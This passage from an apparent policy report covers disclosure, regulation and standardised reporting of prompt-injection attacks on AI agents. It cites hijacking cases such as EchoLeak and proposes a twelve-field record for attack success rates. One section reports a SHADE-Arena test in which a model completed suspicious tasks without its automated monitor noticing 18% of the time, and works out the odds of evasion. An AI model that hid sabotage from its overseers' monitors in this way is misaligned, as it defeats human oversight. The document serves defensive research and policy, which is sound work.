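If researchers had to wait for a complete fix, as China's rules require, they might never be able to publish, whereas a deadline would let them publish even if the flaw remained. However, Project Zero's defence of publishing unfixed flaws doesn't apply to prompt injection. The team argues that it usually reveals only one part of an attack, that attackers would need substantial work to complete it, and that a patch tends to follow soon. A prompt injection can be a complete attack that anyone can paste into an email, and a patch may never arrive.

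Outsiders often can't check whether a developer has fixed a flaw. Cattell and Ghosh note that users of hosted models usually can't see which version they are using and can't reproduce a problem after the developer has dealt with it. A developer that changes its model before reading an accurate report might also dismiss the report as false. Giving the finder access to the old version for a few weeks would help with both problems.

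The case for withholding details also assumes that attackers don't already know them. People in the field know that agents sometimes obey hidden instructions, so concealing the general method protects nobody. Keeping the exact wording of an attack private can help, but perhaps not for long. Willis (2020) reports that Project Zero regularly finds flaws that attackers have already used. This may happen even more often with prompt injections, since trying out a sentence takes so little effort.

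Flaws in hosted agents are, in one respect, easier to keep secret than flaws in ordinary software. Attackers study software patches to work out what was fixed, which is one reason Project Zero publishes details soon after a fix. When a developer fixes an agent on its own servers, attackers have no patch to study, so the developer could keep the attack private for longer while other companies test their own models against it.

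### Where to report an agent flaw

Many companies that sell AI have no public channel for reporting security flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies from the market lists of Gartner, a research firm. It found that 36% had no such channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that provide models, 8% lacked a channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science platforms.

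Policies that do mention AI accept some problems much more readily than others. These are Piao and colleagues' counts of how often policies listed a problem as in or out of scope:

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

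Piao and colleagues put the acceptance rate for prompt injection at 71%, but that is 10 of only 14 mentions in a sample of 264 companies. Most of the companies do not mention prompt injection, so a finder has to guess whether they would treat it as a security problem.

The reasons the companies give for refusing reports are mostly the difficulties described above. Some say that the behaviour is expected, has no demonstrable security impact or can't be reproduced consistently. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because "fully mitigating may be completely infeasible". That justifies not promising a fix, but developers should still accept reports of jailbreaks because they can reduce the success rate or warn their customers.

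These policies are changing quickly. At least twenty companies updated their AI rules in 2024, and more than fifteen had done so in 2025 by August, when the data ends.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know the developers' reporting channels existed. Those who did had trouble working out which problems each channel accepted, and had to fill in a different form for each affected company.

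Forms for reporting AI flaws range from 7 fields, in one of OpenAI's, to 53, in MITRE ATLAS's. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the user accessed it, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said this was critical for deciding what to handle first. Three of the 12 reporting systems allow anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

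One proposal is a single form that a finder can send to many organisations. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form asks about this material because merely possessing the evidence may be illegal, and it directs those reports to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, but a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30.

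FLARE-AI produces each report as a machine-readable file, which the finder can download or send to developers, government agencies and databases of their choice. It doesn't store reports by default. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations involved have committed to receiving reports through it.

A finder with an attack that works on six companies' models would save a lot of time with this form. But the six companies would still have to agree on a publication date, and each extra recipient could leak the report. Project Zero refuses by default to share its reports with third parties because it has seen this cause leaks and delay patches. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the form with security researchers and corrected confusing questions, but they have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

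### Legal protection for researchers

Testing someone else's agent can be legally risky. In the United States, researchers have spent years seeking protection from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Cattell and Ghosh note that following a disclosure process helps researchers show that they acted in good faith. Some companies also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the company's rules.

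Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the process with an adjudicator that Cattell and Ghosh proposed in 2024, would extend these customs to flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities. They also want reports to meet a standard of statistical validity. Without an agreed standard, a finder could present a few unlucky answers as a pattern, or a developer could dismiss a real pattern by citing statistics that no outsider can check. For a prompt injection, the finder would report both how many times they tried the attack and how many times it worked.

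In 2025, Longpre and other researchers called for standardised reports, legal protection and a way to pass reports along the supply chain. FLARE-AI is an attempt to standardise the reports and build a way to pass them along.

Legal protection for people who report flaws has spread unevenly. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the disclosure policies that mention AI, but in only 18% of those that don't. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues still describe this protection as essential. Developers mostly still decide for themselves whether a report about their model's behaviour is valid.

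A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it, but a test of an email agent may involve the mail provider and a website owner too. Its conditions can be vague. One policy that Piao and colleagues quote prohibits any action that "could potentially harm our LLM systems", which a strict lawyer could apply to almost any successful attack. Researchers would be safer with a policy that specifically allowed prompt injection tests on their own accounts, with invented data.

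AI developers now also need other companies' cooperation, because their models find flaws in other people's software. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) cites the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for reporting such flaws. The two companies could reasonably follow matching rules when an outsider reports a flaw in one of their agents.

### What a system card can leave out

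A developer could publish much more about its tests without helping attackers. For example, a bank can better judge an attack's success rate if it knows that the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios with a particular filter on, and these details are of almost no use to a criminal. Project Zero makes a similar argument about announcing that a product has a flaw without giving the details. It reasons that everyone already assumes complex software has flaws.

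It is slightly harder to decide whether to publish attack success rates for each channel. If a system card showed that attacks through group chats nearly always work, some attackers would try group chats first. But an attacker can easily find this out with a private account, while few deployers have time to test every channel. Publishing the rates therefore probably helps defenders more than attackers, although a developer that has just found a serious weakness could reasonably take a few weeks to reduce it before publishing.

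Publishing the attack texts themselves is risky because attackers can copy them, they may work on other companies' models, and nobody can promise a complete fix. If the published texts end up in training data, a model may also learn to resist those exact texts, and its test score will then improve more than its security.

But if the attack texts stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether 1,000 attacks represent 1,000 ideas or 20, or whether the developer chose weak ones. Deployers also can't replay the attacks on their own installations. Someone independent of the developer should therefore see the texts, most obviously auditors with confidential access. They could rerun a random sample of the attacks, count the distinct techniques and publish their findings without the texts.

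Putting these considerations together, a reasonable arrangement might look like this:

| Material | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates, number of attempts, model version and safeguards | Everyone | With the system card |
| General descriptions of the techniques | Everyone | With the system card, or after a short delay for a new technique |
| Exact attack texts and records of the runs | Auditors | Before or soon after release |
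| Attack texts that work on other companies' models | Those companies | As soon as the developer knows |
| The full set of attack texts | Researchers who apply | After an embargo |
| The full set of attack texts | Everyone | Once they rarely work on models still in use |

Some researchers already do part of this. *Voluntary Servitude* shows one example from each family of attacks and gives its proposed defence in full, so that defenders don't have to wait. The complete set of attacks will be available only on request, for research, after the embargo. This depends on somebody being able to tell researchers from impostors, but it is still safer than posting the texts online. *Protocol-Level Attacks* withheld the exploit code and the exact locations of the flaws for 90 days, with full release planned afterwards. That makes more sense for defects in code, which a vendor can repair, than for text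 that might work on many models.

Bieringer and colleagues suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which they call disclosure datasets. Developers could then prepare for many attacks at once instead of processing thousands of separate reports. But an attack found just after one batch goes out would have to wait for the next, so a dangerous one should go to the affected companies immediately.

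An early notice without technical details could help deployers sooner. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would try this for its own reports. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but publishes no technical details. These notices are mainly meant to alert companies that build products on the vendor's software and will have to pass on its fix. Google Project Zero was still adding notices to its public list, *Reporting Transparency*, in November 2026.

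The same notice would suit agents well, because many companies build products on a few developers' models. If Aim had published one for EchoLeak in January 2025, Microsoft's customers would have known for months that Copilot had an unfixed flaw. They couldn't have repaired it, but a cautious bank could have limited the files and emails Copilot could read.

The attacks in a benchmark could also be published once the benchmark is retired. This would let outsiders check past results and let deployers test their own agents. Someone should first run the attacks on other companies' current models, though, since an attack that no longer works on one developer's models may still work on another's.

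## How regulators, auditors and buyers use and misread the numbers

Once a figure is public, people who had no part in the test can base rules on it. A bank could refuse any agent with an attack success rate above 1%, or a regulator could make 1% the legal limit. The payment card industry and the US government similarly wrote CVSS scores into binding rules, though the government has since replaced its rule.

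### The card industry's pass mark

PCI DSS, the security standard that businesses handling payment cards must follow, requires a scan for known vulnerabilities at least once every three months. Internet-facing systems generally pass only if the scan finds nothing with a CVSS score of 4.0 or higher, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans*. Some problems, such as a default password, cause a failure regardless of the scores.

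A café owner who knows nothing about security can understand "pass" and "fail", and so can the café's bank. The rule also helps by getting businesses to scan, fix what they find and scan again. The council admits that a clean scan isn't always possible, because new vulnerabilities can appear between the first scan and the rescan. It therefore accepts a set of scans that together show the business dealt with everything in time.

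But the pass mark puts far too much weight on the difference between 3.9 and 4.0. The café must fix a 4.0 that nobody has ever exploited but can pass with a 3.9 still in place. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 order to federal agencies, warns that attackers often get a foothold through a flaw with a low score and then use other flaws to gain more control.

The result also depends on who supplies the score. Qualys' *Reasons for PCI Compliance Status* says its scanning service imports scores from NIST's database and assigns its own if a vulnerability has no CVE identifier. Now that NIST scores fewer vulnerabilities, the score that decides whether a café passes may come from the company that made the faulty software.

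The council doesn't apply the pass mark to scans of internal systems. Businesses fix the vulnerabilities found in those scans according to their own ranking of the risks, as Holloway and Bloomfield explain in *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*. This is more sensible in principle, because a business knows which of its machines matter, but it also lets a careless business rank everything as unimportant. An approved outside vendor has to run the external scans, while a business's own staff can run the internal ones, so the council uses the cruder pass mark where an outsider can check the result.

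### Federal deadlines, from severity to exploitation

CISA can issue binding operational directives, which are compulsory orders to US civilian agencies. A 2015 directive gave agencies 30 days to fix critical vulnerabilities on systems reachable from the internet. Its 2019 replacement, *BOD 19-02*, cut this to 15 days and added a 30-day deadline for vulnerabilities rated "high". Agencies that missed a deadline had to explain themselves within three working days, and their leaders received scorecards.

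The deadlines changed what agencies did. CISA reports a "substantial decrease" after 2015 in critical vulnerabilities that stayed open for more than 30 days. It gives no figures, and fewer late repairs don't necessarily mean fewer break-ins, but the decrease is decent evidence that a simple rule can get a large bureaucracy to act.

It is less clear that agencies were fixing the right vulnerabilities. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 22-01*, a presentation about its later directive, counts 56,342 high and critical vulnerabilities as of July 2022, and only 787 on the agency's list of those known to be exploited. Even if all 787 had high or critical scores, they would make up 1.4% of the total. The list is incomplete, but CISA estimates that attackers have publicly exploited less than 4% of all vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers. An agency that fixed vulnerabilities in order of score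 would therefore spend most of its time on flaws that nobody was known to have exploited.

The 2021 directive told agencies to fix the flaws on the exploited list, usually within two weeks, or within six months if the identifier dated from before 2021. It did not penalise agencies that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The directive led agencies to fix flaws in a better order, but often too late. By CISA's figures, attackers use 42% of exploited vulnerabilities on the day of disclosure and half within two days, so a two-week deadline often falls after the first attack. The list also can't protect the first victim, because it only includes flaws that have already been exploited.

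CISA (2026) replaced the severity deadlines on 10 June with a directive that asks four questions. The agency has to work out whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. CISA itself answers the other three for every CVE identifier, according to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026): whether the vulnerability is on the exploited list, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control. These are the resulting deadlines, from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*:

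| Exposed to the internet | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Not on the exploited list | On the exploited list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial or total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
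| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

Suppose EchoLeak had been a flaw in software that agencies installed themselves. Under the 2019 rule, the deadline would have been 15 days with Microsoft's score of 9.3 and 30 days with the NVD's 7.5. Under the new rule, CISA's published answers (not exploited, automatable, total control) would set a deadline of three days for an exposed machine and 60 for any other. CISA at first rated the impact "partial", which would have allowed 14 days for the exposed machine. Disagreement about the inputs can still change the deadline, but an agency can see exactly which answer changed it.

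Unlike CVSS, the decision tree takes limited account of success rates. It defines partial control to include flaws that give an attacker only a low random chance of total control, but it doesn't specify how low. An analyst would have to decide whether one hijacking in 200 attempts counts as low when the attacker can easily make 200 attempts.

It is too early to know whether the new rule works. Agencies do not have to meet its deadlines in every case until about 7 December 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. FedRAMP (2026), which vets cloud services for the US government, is making matching rules mandatory for its suppliers by the same date. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs asked the magazine who would make sure that agencies assess their risks rather than tick boxes, given the cuts to CISA's budget and staff.

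### What the law asks of AI developers

None of the main laws on AI developers sets a pass mark for prompt injection comparable to the one the payment card industry uses in its own security rules. Some require a method of testing, some require test results, and others require only a report after something has gone wrong.

| Law | Method | Test results | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluations, including adversarial tests, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Mainly for the regulator | Serious incidents |
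| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Product security rules from December 2027 | No agent success rates | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework | Summaries for catastrophic risk | Within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published framework | Much like California's | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | A published framework and a yearly audit, both from 2028 | Machine-readable summaries for catastrophic risk | Within 72 hours |

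The AI Act is the most explicit about testing. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, conduct and document adversarial tests, and report serious incidents. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, mainly by writing a safety framework and sending the EU's AI Office a report on each model. A bank comparing two agents may not see that report. The code focuses on large-scale dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control, so a developer could follow it closely and still tell customers little about hijacked email. Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, which Longpre and colleagues cite as an early example of mandatory incident reporting for AI.

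The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products with a digital connection. Companies used to disclose vulnerabilities mostly voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026), but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). They report through a platform that opened the same day and is run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (cyberresilienceact.eu, *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting*, 2026). They must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours (itcko, *Cyber Resilience Act*).

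The reporting duty would not have covered EchoLeak, because nobody is known to have exploited it. An agent that runs entirely on its developer's servers may also fall outside the Act. Reports go to the authorities, so a customer may hear nothing. According to the European Commission, the national team that receives a report can delay sharing it with its counterparts in other countries if it has good security reasons.

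The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of that risk, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can publish this information in a system card.

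Catastrophic risk means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition mentions theft, so an agent that steals while acting without supervision could in principle qualify. But the property company's agent could pay only $2,000 at a time without approval, so it would have to make over half a million fraudulent payments in one incident to exceed $1 billion. A developer could therefore comply fully without publishing any prompt injection rates, and never have to file an incident report with the state even if the agents of thousands of its customers were hijacked.

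The legislature noticed that voluntary reports were uneven, and in its findings it called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the law lets developers choose their own assessments. It encourages them to follow or improve on industry best practice but doesn't require them to do either.

New York and Illinois have largely copied this approach. DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar apart from Illinois's audits. New York uses the same size thresholds as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to IRMI, the public reporting form will have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. These fields don't include the model's version or its safeguards. The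 law lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the state may eventually ask for more.

Illinois requires developers to publish summaries of their results in a machine-readable format, to help people verify claims about models. A researcher could then collect every developer's results automatically. But the results won't be comparable if one developer gave its attacker 200 attempts and another gave it one.

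### What an auditor can vouch for

From 2028, large developers in Illinois will need an independent audit every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from transparency to verification. Buyers could easily misread "verification", because the auditor mainly checks compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency reports.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has sensible rules on independence. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. Its report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls and explain how the auditor reached its conclusions. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary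 and a redacted copy. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

These rules don't require the auditor to attack a model or to judge whether the developer's own attacks were strong enough. If a developer promised an easy test in its framework and ran it, the auditor could correctly find that the company had kept its promise. That finding would be useful, since companies do break promises, but a hospital could learn almost nothing from it about whether to let an agent read its mail.

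Auditors of agent security could vouch for three quite different claims. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex. This was an outside test rather than an audit in Brundage and colleagues' sense, but it is a useful case because Anthropic published many of the details. No attack succeeded against Claude Code with auto mode on.

| Claim | What an auditor would check | What is known about the Trajectory Labs test |
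|---|---|---|
| The tester ran the test as described | Records of each run, with versions and settings | 72 scenarios, with ten attempts each, on the versions available on 17 July |
| The test was adequate | Whether the attacks were strong, varied and relevant to the product | The attacks were new to Anthropic but optimised against an older model; the companies' own browser safeguards were absent |
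| The system is safe | The deployed product, what it can reach, and attacks outside the test | Rehberger hijacked Opus 5 in 10 of 15 runs the following month |

An auditor with the records could settle the first claim almost completely. Judging the second requires expertise, and two competent auditors might disagree. One might praise Trajectory Labs for using scenarios that Anthropic had never seen, while the other might object that nobody had adapted the attacks to the models under test. No auditor could establish the third claim for every customer, because the same hijacking would have very different consequences for the museum and the property company. An auditor could reasonably say only that an agent is safe enough for a particular job with particular permissions.

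A reader who sees "independently tested" and "0%" on the same page will probably conclude that the outside testers endorse the 0%, although the evidence may show only that they tested the model. Readers can make this mistake even when both statements are true. VentureBeat, in an article about the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, compares three developers and lists the organisations that tested each one's models. It lists Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research for Anthropic, and "400+ external testers" for OpenAI. The list suggests that outsiders examined the models, but it doesn't show what they had access to, what they concluded, or whether they would endorse the published rates.

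The payment card industry has had the same confusion. Holloway and Bloomfield's slides stress to businesses that a vulnerability scan is not a penetration test, in which someone tries to break in. A café that passes a scan knows that the scanner found no known vulnerabilities above the pass mark, but not how the café would fare against a determined thief.

Timing makes an annual audit of an agent even harder to interpret. Anthropic released three Opus models between May and September 2026, so a yearly report could cover models that most customers had already stopped using. This is a fairly good argument for Illinois's decision to audit the company's procedures rather than a particular model, since procedures may last longer. But the buyer then needs a separate, more recent source for the model's attack success rate.

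### Who gains from publishing

VentureBeat's article on Opus 4.6 illustrates how openness can put a developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic published attack success rates for each surface, for different numbers of attempts, and with and without safeguards. OpenAI published benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 without these breakdowns. Google called Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet" and reported improvements over its earlier models, but no absolute rates.

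The article credits Anthropic with setting a new standard, but its most alarming prompt injection figure, 78.6%, is for Anthropic's model, and the table cells for Google contain no headline number. A hurried buyer could mistake Google's more limited disclosure for evidence that Gemini is safer.

Even this fairly careful article leaves out some of the test conditions. It begins with an attack that failed 200 times out of 200 in a coding environment, then describes moving "that same attack" to a desktop, although the two tests necessarily used different tasks. Later, it refers to attackers who get through the defences "more than half the time". That was true on the desktop, where the rate with safeguards reached 57.1% after 200 attempts, compared with zero in the coding test.

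VentureBeat and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from another of Anthropic's numbers. In a test called SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 completed suspicious tasks without alerting an automated monitor 18% of the time. VentureBeat presented this as a warning that the agent could evade its maker's monitor. Anthropic used it in a report on sabotage to argue that a model with hidden goals would very probably get caught.

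Both readings can be right, depending on how many times the model has to succeed. If each attempt independently had an 18% chance of going undetected, a plan that needed three undetected actions in a row would work about 0.6% of the time. A plan that needed just one undetected action in ten tries would work about 86% of the time, provided nobody intervened after the failures. Readers can't tell from the 18% alone which situation is more realistic.

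Disclosing little doesn't fully protect a developer, because outsiders can run their own tests. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems, raised the jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5% over longer conversations. Sales presentations will presumably compare that figure with Anthropic's almost identical 78.6%, even though Anthropic's figure is for prompt injection, not jailbreaks.

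Buyers could change these incentives. VentureBeat advises them to ask every vendor for rates by surface and by number of attempts, and to count missing data as a risk. A vendor that published no figures would then look worse than one that published bad ones. This would work only if enough large customers did it, since a single small firm that asks Google for unpublished rates probably won't get them.

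A fixed threshold would create a different problem by penalizing companies that test with stronger attackers. If a government bought only coding agents with a per-attempt rate below 1%, Opus 5 would have qualified in July with 0.56%. When Anthropic later used a stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios, the rate was 90.93%. Under this rule, the company would have lost the contract for learning something important about its model, while a competitor still testing with its old attacker would have kept its contract.

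A developer could also pass in less obvious ways. All the successful desktop attacks on Opus 5 in July came in one scenario out of 14, so leaving that scenario out would have lowered the attack success rate from 0.54% to zero. The developer could also count attempts instead of scenarios, test only with every safeguard on, or choose the channel where its model does best. Each choice might have an innocent explanation, and a procurement officer who received only the final percentage could not detect any of them.

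Anthropic's sabotage report contains thresholds that seem more useful. It lists conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold, such as a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena. Anthropic still runs the test and could make it easier. But it announced the limit when its model scored 18%, so it would have to explain why if it later moved the limit or dropped the test.

### The case for a simple number

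Critics of simple scores, who tend to be security specialists, can forget how little time most buyers have. A dental practice that wants an agent to handle appointment emails won't read seven pages on prompt injection, let alone compare them with another company's seven. Without a simple score, the practice will probably choose by price or pick a brand the receptionist already uses, and even a flawed score could easily lead to a better decision.

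The software record supports this argument. The 2015 deadline for critical vulnerabilities was crude, but agencies fixed more of them on time. CISA calls the CVSS base score alone "insufficient to drive prioritization" but accepts that CVSS has a place in large-scale automation, where programs have to sort thousands of vulnerabilities without waiting for a person. A vendor can also hide a bad result in a long list of conditions, and an official who has to weigh a dozen factors can justify almost any decision.

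However, a better simple rule may be able to replace a bad simple score. CISA's new directive is in some ways simpler than CVSS, since an agency has to answer only one question itself. It is better because it accounts for things that affect the danger, including where the machine is.

The dental practice could likewise ask whether the agent reads messages from strangers, whether it can see patients' records, and whether it can send anything without a person's approval. The receptionist can answer all three questions in a few minutes, and no developer can improve the answers by choosing a weaker attacker. If all three answers are yes, the practice should remove one of those abilities before it worries about whether the rate is 0.5% or 2%.

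Published rates would still help the practice choose a product, but they are more useful for rejecting an agent than for approving one. If a weak attacker hijacks an agent in 30% of attempts, a strong attacker will almost certainly do at least as well, so the practice can reject that agent. A rate of 0.5% for a weak attacker doesn't show how often a strong one would succeed.

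## A minimum record for an agent security result

Everything a buyer needs to judge one attack success rate would fit on a page. No standard requires AI developers to publish this information, but people who report software flaws or test models for dangerous capabilities already use forms that cover some of it.

### What existing formats supply and lack

The closest reporting standard is STREAM, which covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, and drew it up after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some depend on whether people or a model graded the answers, and others on whether the developer compared the model with humans.

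Under STREAM, a developer should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of questions, the scoring method, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. The developer should also state what result would prove its conclusions wrong.

McCaslin and colleagues give an example of why such details matter. OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in a published test about laboratory protocols with open-ended ones, to make the test harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but a reader who didn't know about the change would wrongly treat the new scores as comparable to scores on the original.

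STREAM has no fields for describing an attacker, because the tests it covers measure what a model can do for the person using it. Evaluators therefore don't have to record how an attacker's text reached the model or which accounts the model could access. McCaslin and colleagues expect that STREAM could be extended fairly easily to subjects such as cybersecurity, but it would need several new fields to cover prompt injection.

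A CVSS vector string is much shorter. Microsoft's string for EchoLeak records eight choices in 44 characters. It starts with the version of CVSS and then gives each metric with its value, so "AV:N" means that the attack vector is the network. A CVSS calculator will reject a string that lacks any of the eight. System cards would be easier to use if they were also rejected for leaving out a condition. But the string describes a flaw rather than a test, so it has no fields for the number of attempts and successes or the date of the attacks.

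The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), from the standards body OASIS, is a file format for security advisories. A CSAF file can list a product's affected versions and the available remedies, and it must include a dated revision history. A deployer's software can read thousands of these files and match them against the programs the deployer runs.

VEX, short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, is a statement that a supplier can publish in a CSAF file or several other formats. It gives a product one of four statuses for a given vulnerability: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier that chooses "not affected" has to explain why. For example, the product may include a faulty library but never run the faulty part.

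Like a CVE record, both formats work well for yes-or-no answers, but marking a product "affected" doesn't show how often an attack succeeds. CSAF has a field for a CVSS score but none for an attack success rate. A developer could put the rate in the free-text notes, but other companies' software could not reliably find it there or compare it.

The AI Vulnerability Database already publishes test results in a regular format. One entry (AVID, 2026) lists the developer (Google), the company that hosted the model (Together AI), the model (gemma-3n-E4B-it), the automated scanner that attacked it, the counts (20 out of 256) and a score of 7.8. But the text describes the 20 as failures, while the column heading is "Passed". Readers can't tell whether the model is nearly defenceless, having resisted only 7.8% of the attacks, or fairly robust, having failed to resist only 7.8%. One more sentence in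 the entry would have made this clear.

### Twelve fields

The record below is a proposal that no standards body has endorsed. Five of its fields come from STREAM or CSAF, four extend items in STREAM, CVSS or CSAF, and the three marked "new" have no real counterpart in any of them. The record includes those three because readers have misunderstood published results that lacked them.

| Field | What the developer writes down | Origin | A wrong decision its absence permits |
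|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | The model, the product and the exact version of each | STREAM, CSAF | A deployer goes on trusting an old rate after its agent has switched to a new model. |
| Configuration and safeguards | The reasoning setting, filters and approval rules in force | STREAM | A company that builds on the bare model relies on a rate for the protected product. |
| Surface and channel | The kind of environment, and the route by which the attacker's text arrived | New | A firm buys an email agent because the model did well at coding. |
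| Attacker's knowledge and attempts | What the attacker could see, whether they could adapt, and their tries per scenario | Partly CVSS | A buyer prefers a model that attackers tried once to one that they tried 200 times. |
| Attack source and date | Who wrote the attacks, when, and against which models | New | A buyer takes resistance to last year's attacks for resistance to this year's. |
| Unit of counting | Successes and totals, both for attempts and for scenarios | Partly STREAM | A bank compares one vendor's share of attempts with another's share of scenarios. |
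| Success criterion | What counted as a success, and who or what judged it | STREAM | A hospital worried about leaks accepts a rate that counted only fraudulent payments. |
| Margin of error | A confidence interval, and whether it treats attempts or scenarios as the sample | STREAM | A customer pays extra for a lead that came down to one lucky scenario. |
| Consequence and permissions | What the agent could read and do, and what harm the successful attacks did | Partly CVSS | A company connects its bank account because of a low rate for an agent that couldn't make payments. |
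| Tester and funding | Who ran the test, who paid, and who could stop publication | Partly CSAF | A regulator mistakes a vendor's own test for an independent audit. |
| Known exclusions | What the test left out, and any results the developer withheld | New | A customer switches on a feature that nobody has tested. |
| Changes since the last report | Corrections, stronger attackers and retired tests | CSAF | A deployer drops a product because its rate went up when only the attacker had improved. |

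Some of the partial matches are loose. CVSS records what access an attacker needs but not how many tries they had. It also rates the damage from an attack but doesn't list the agent's permissions. CSAF requires an advisory to name its publisher, but readers also need to know who paid for the test.

A developer that can't or won't fill in a field should write "not measured" or "not disclosed". Readers could then follow the National Vulnerability Database's custom of assuming the worst. If a record doesn't name the safeguards, they would assume every safeguard was on, and if it doesn't give the number of attempts, they would assume one. This would give developers with a good answer a reason to supply it.

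Most people will never read twelve fields, so the record also needs a short form that a journalist can copy. For Anthropic's best-known result from July, the short form might be "Opus 5 in Cowork, auto mode on: 0 of 129 browser scenarios, ten attempts each, Anthropic's own test". That would fit under a headline. The Decoder reported the number of scenarios but left out the ten attempts, which readers need to judge how hard the testers tried.

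### Two results written out in full

The Anthropic result is the zero from the Claude Opus 5 card, and the OpenAI result is GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark. "Blank" marks details that the card omits from its description of the test.

| Field | Anthropic, Opus 5 in the browser, July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Final snapshot of Opus 5, run in Claude Cowork. Blank: Cowork's version | A "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra. Blank: which checkpoint, and whether customers get the same one |
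| Configuration and safeguards | Extended reasoning on; auto mode on. Blank: auto mode's version | Safeguards on. Blank: which ones, and the reasoning setting |
| Surface and channel | Browser; the agent met the attacks in screenshots or page text. Blank: a rate for each | Coding, tool use and desktop. Blank: the channels |
| Attacker's knowledge and attempts | Professional red-teamers; ten attempts per scenario. Blank: what they knew and could see | Up to 15 attempts per scenario. Blank: what the attackers knew and could see |
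| Attack source and date | Environments never used in training. Blank: when the red-teamers wrote the attacks, and against which model | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests in early 2026 and April. Blank: the models they were written for |
| Unit of counting | 0% of attempts; 0 of 129 scenarios | An 8.5% estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. Blank: the number of scenarios, runs and successes |
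| Success criterion | A program in each environment checks. Blank: what it checks for | The agent takes a harmful action. Blank: who or what decides |
| Margin of error | Blank | Blank |
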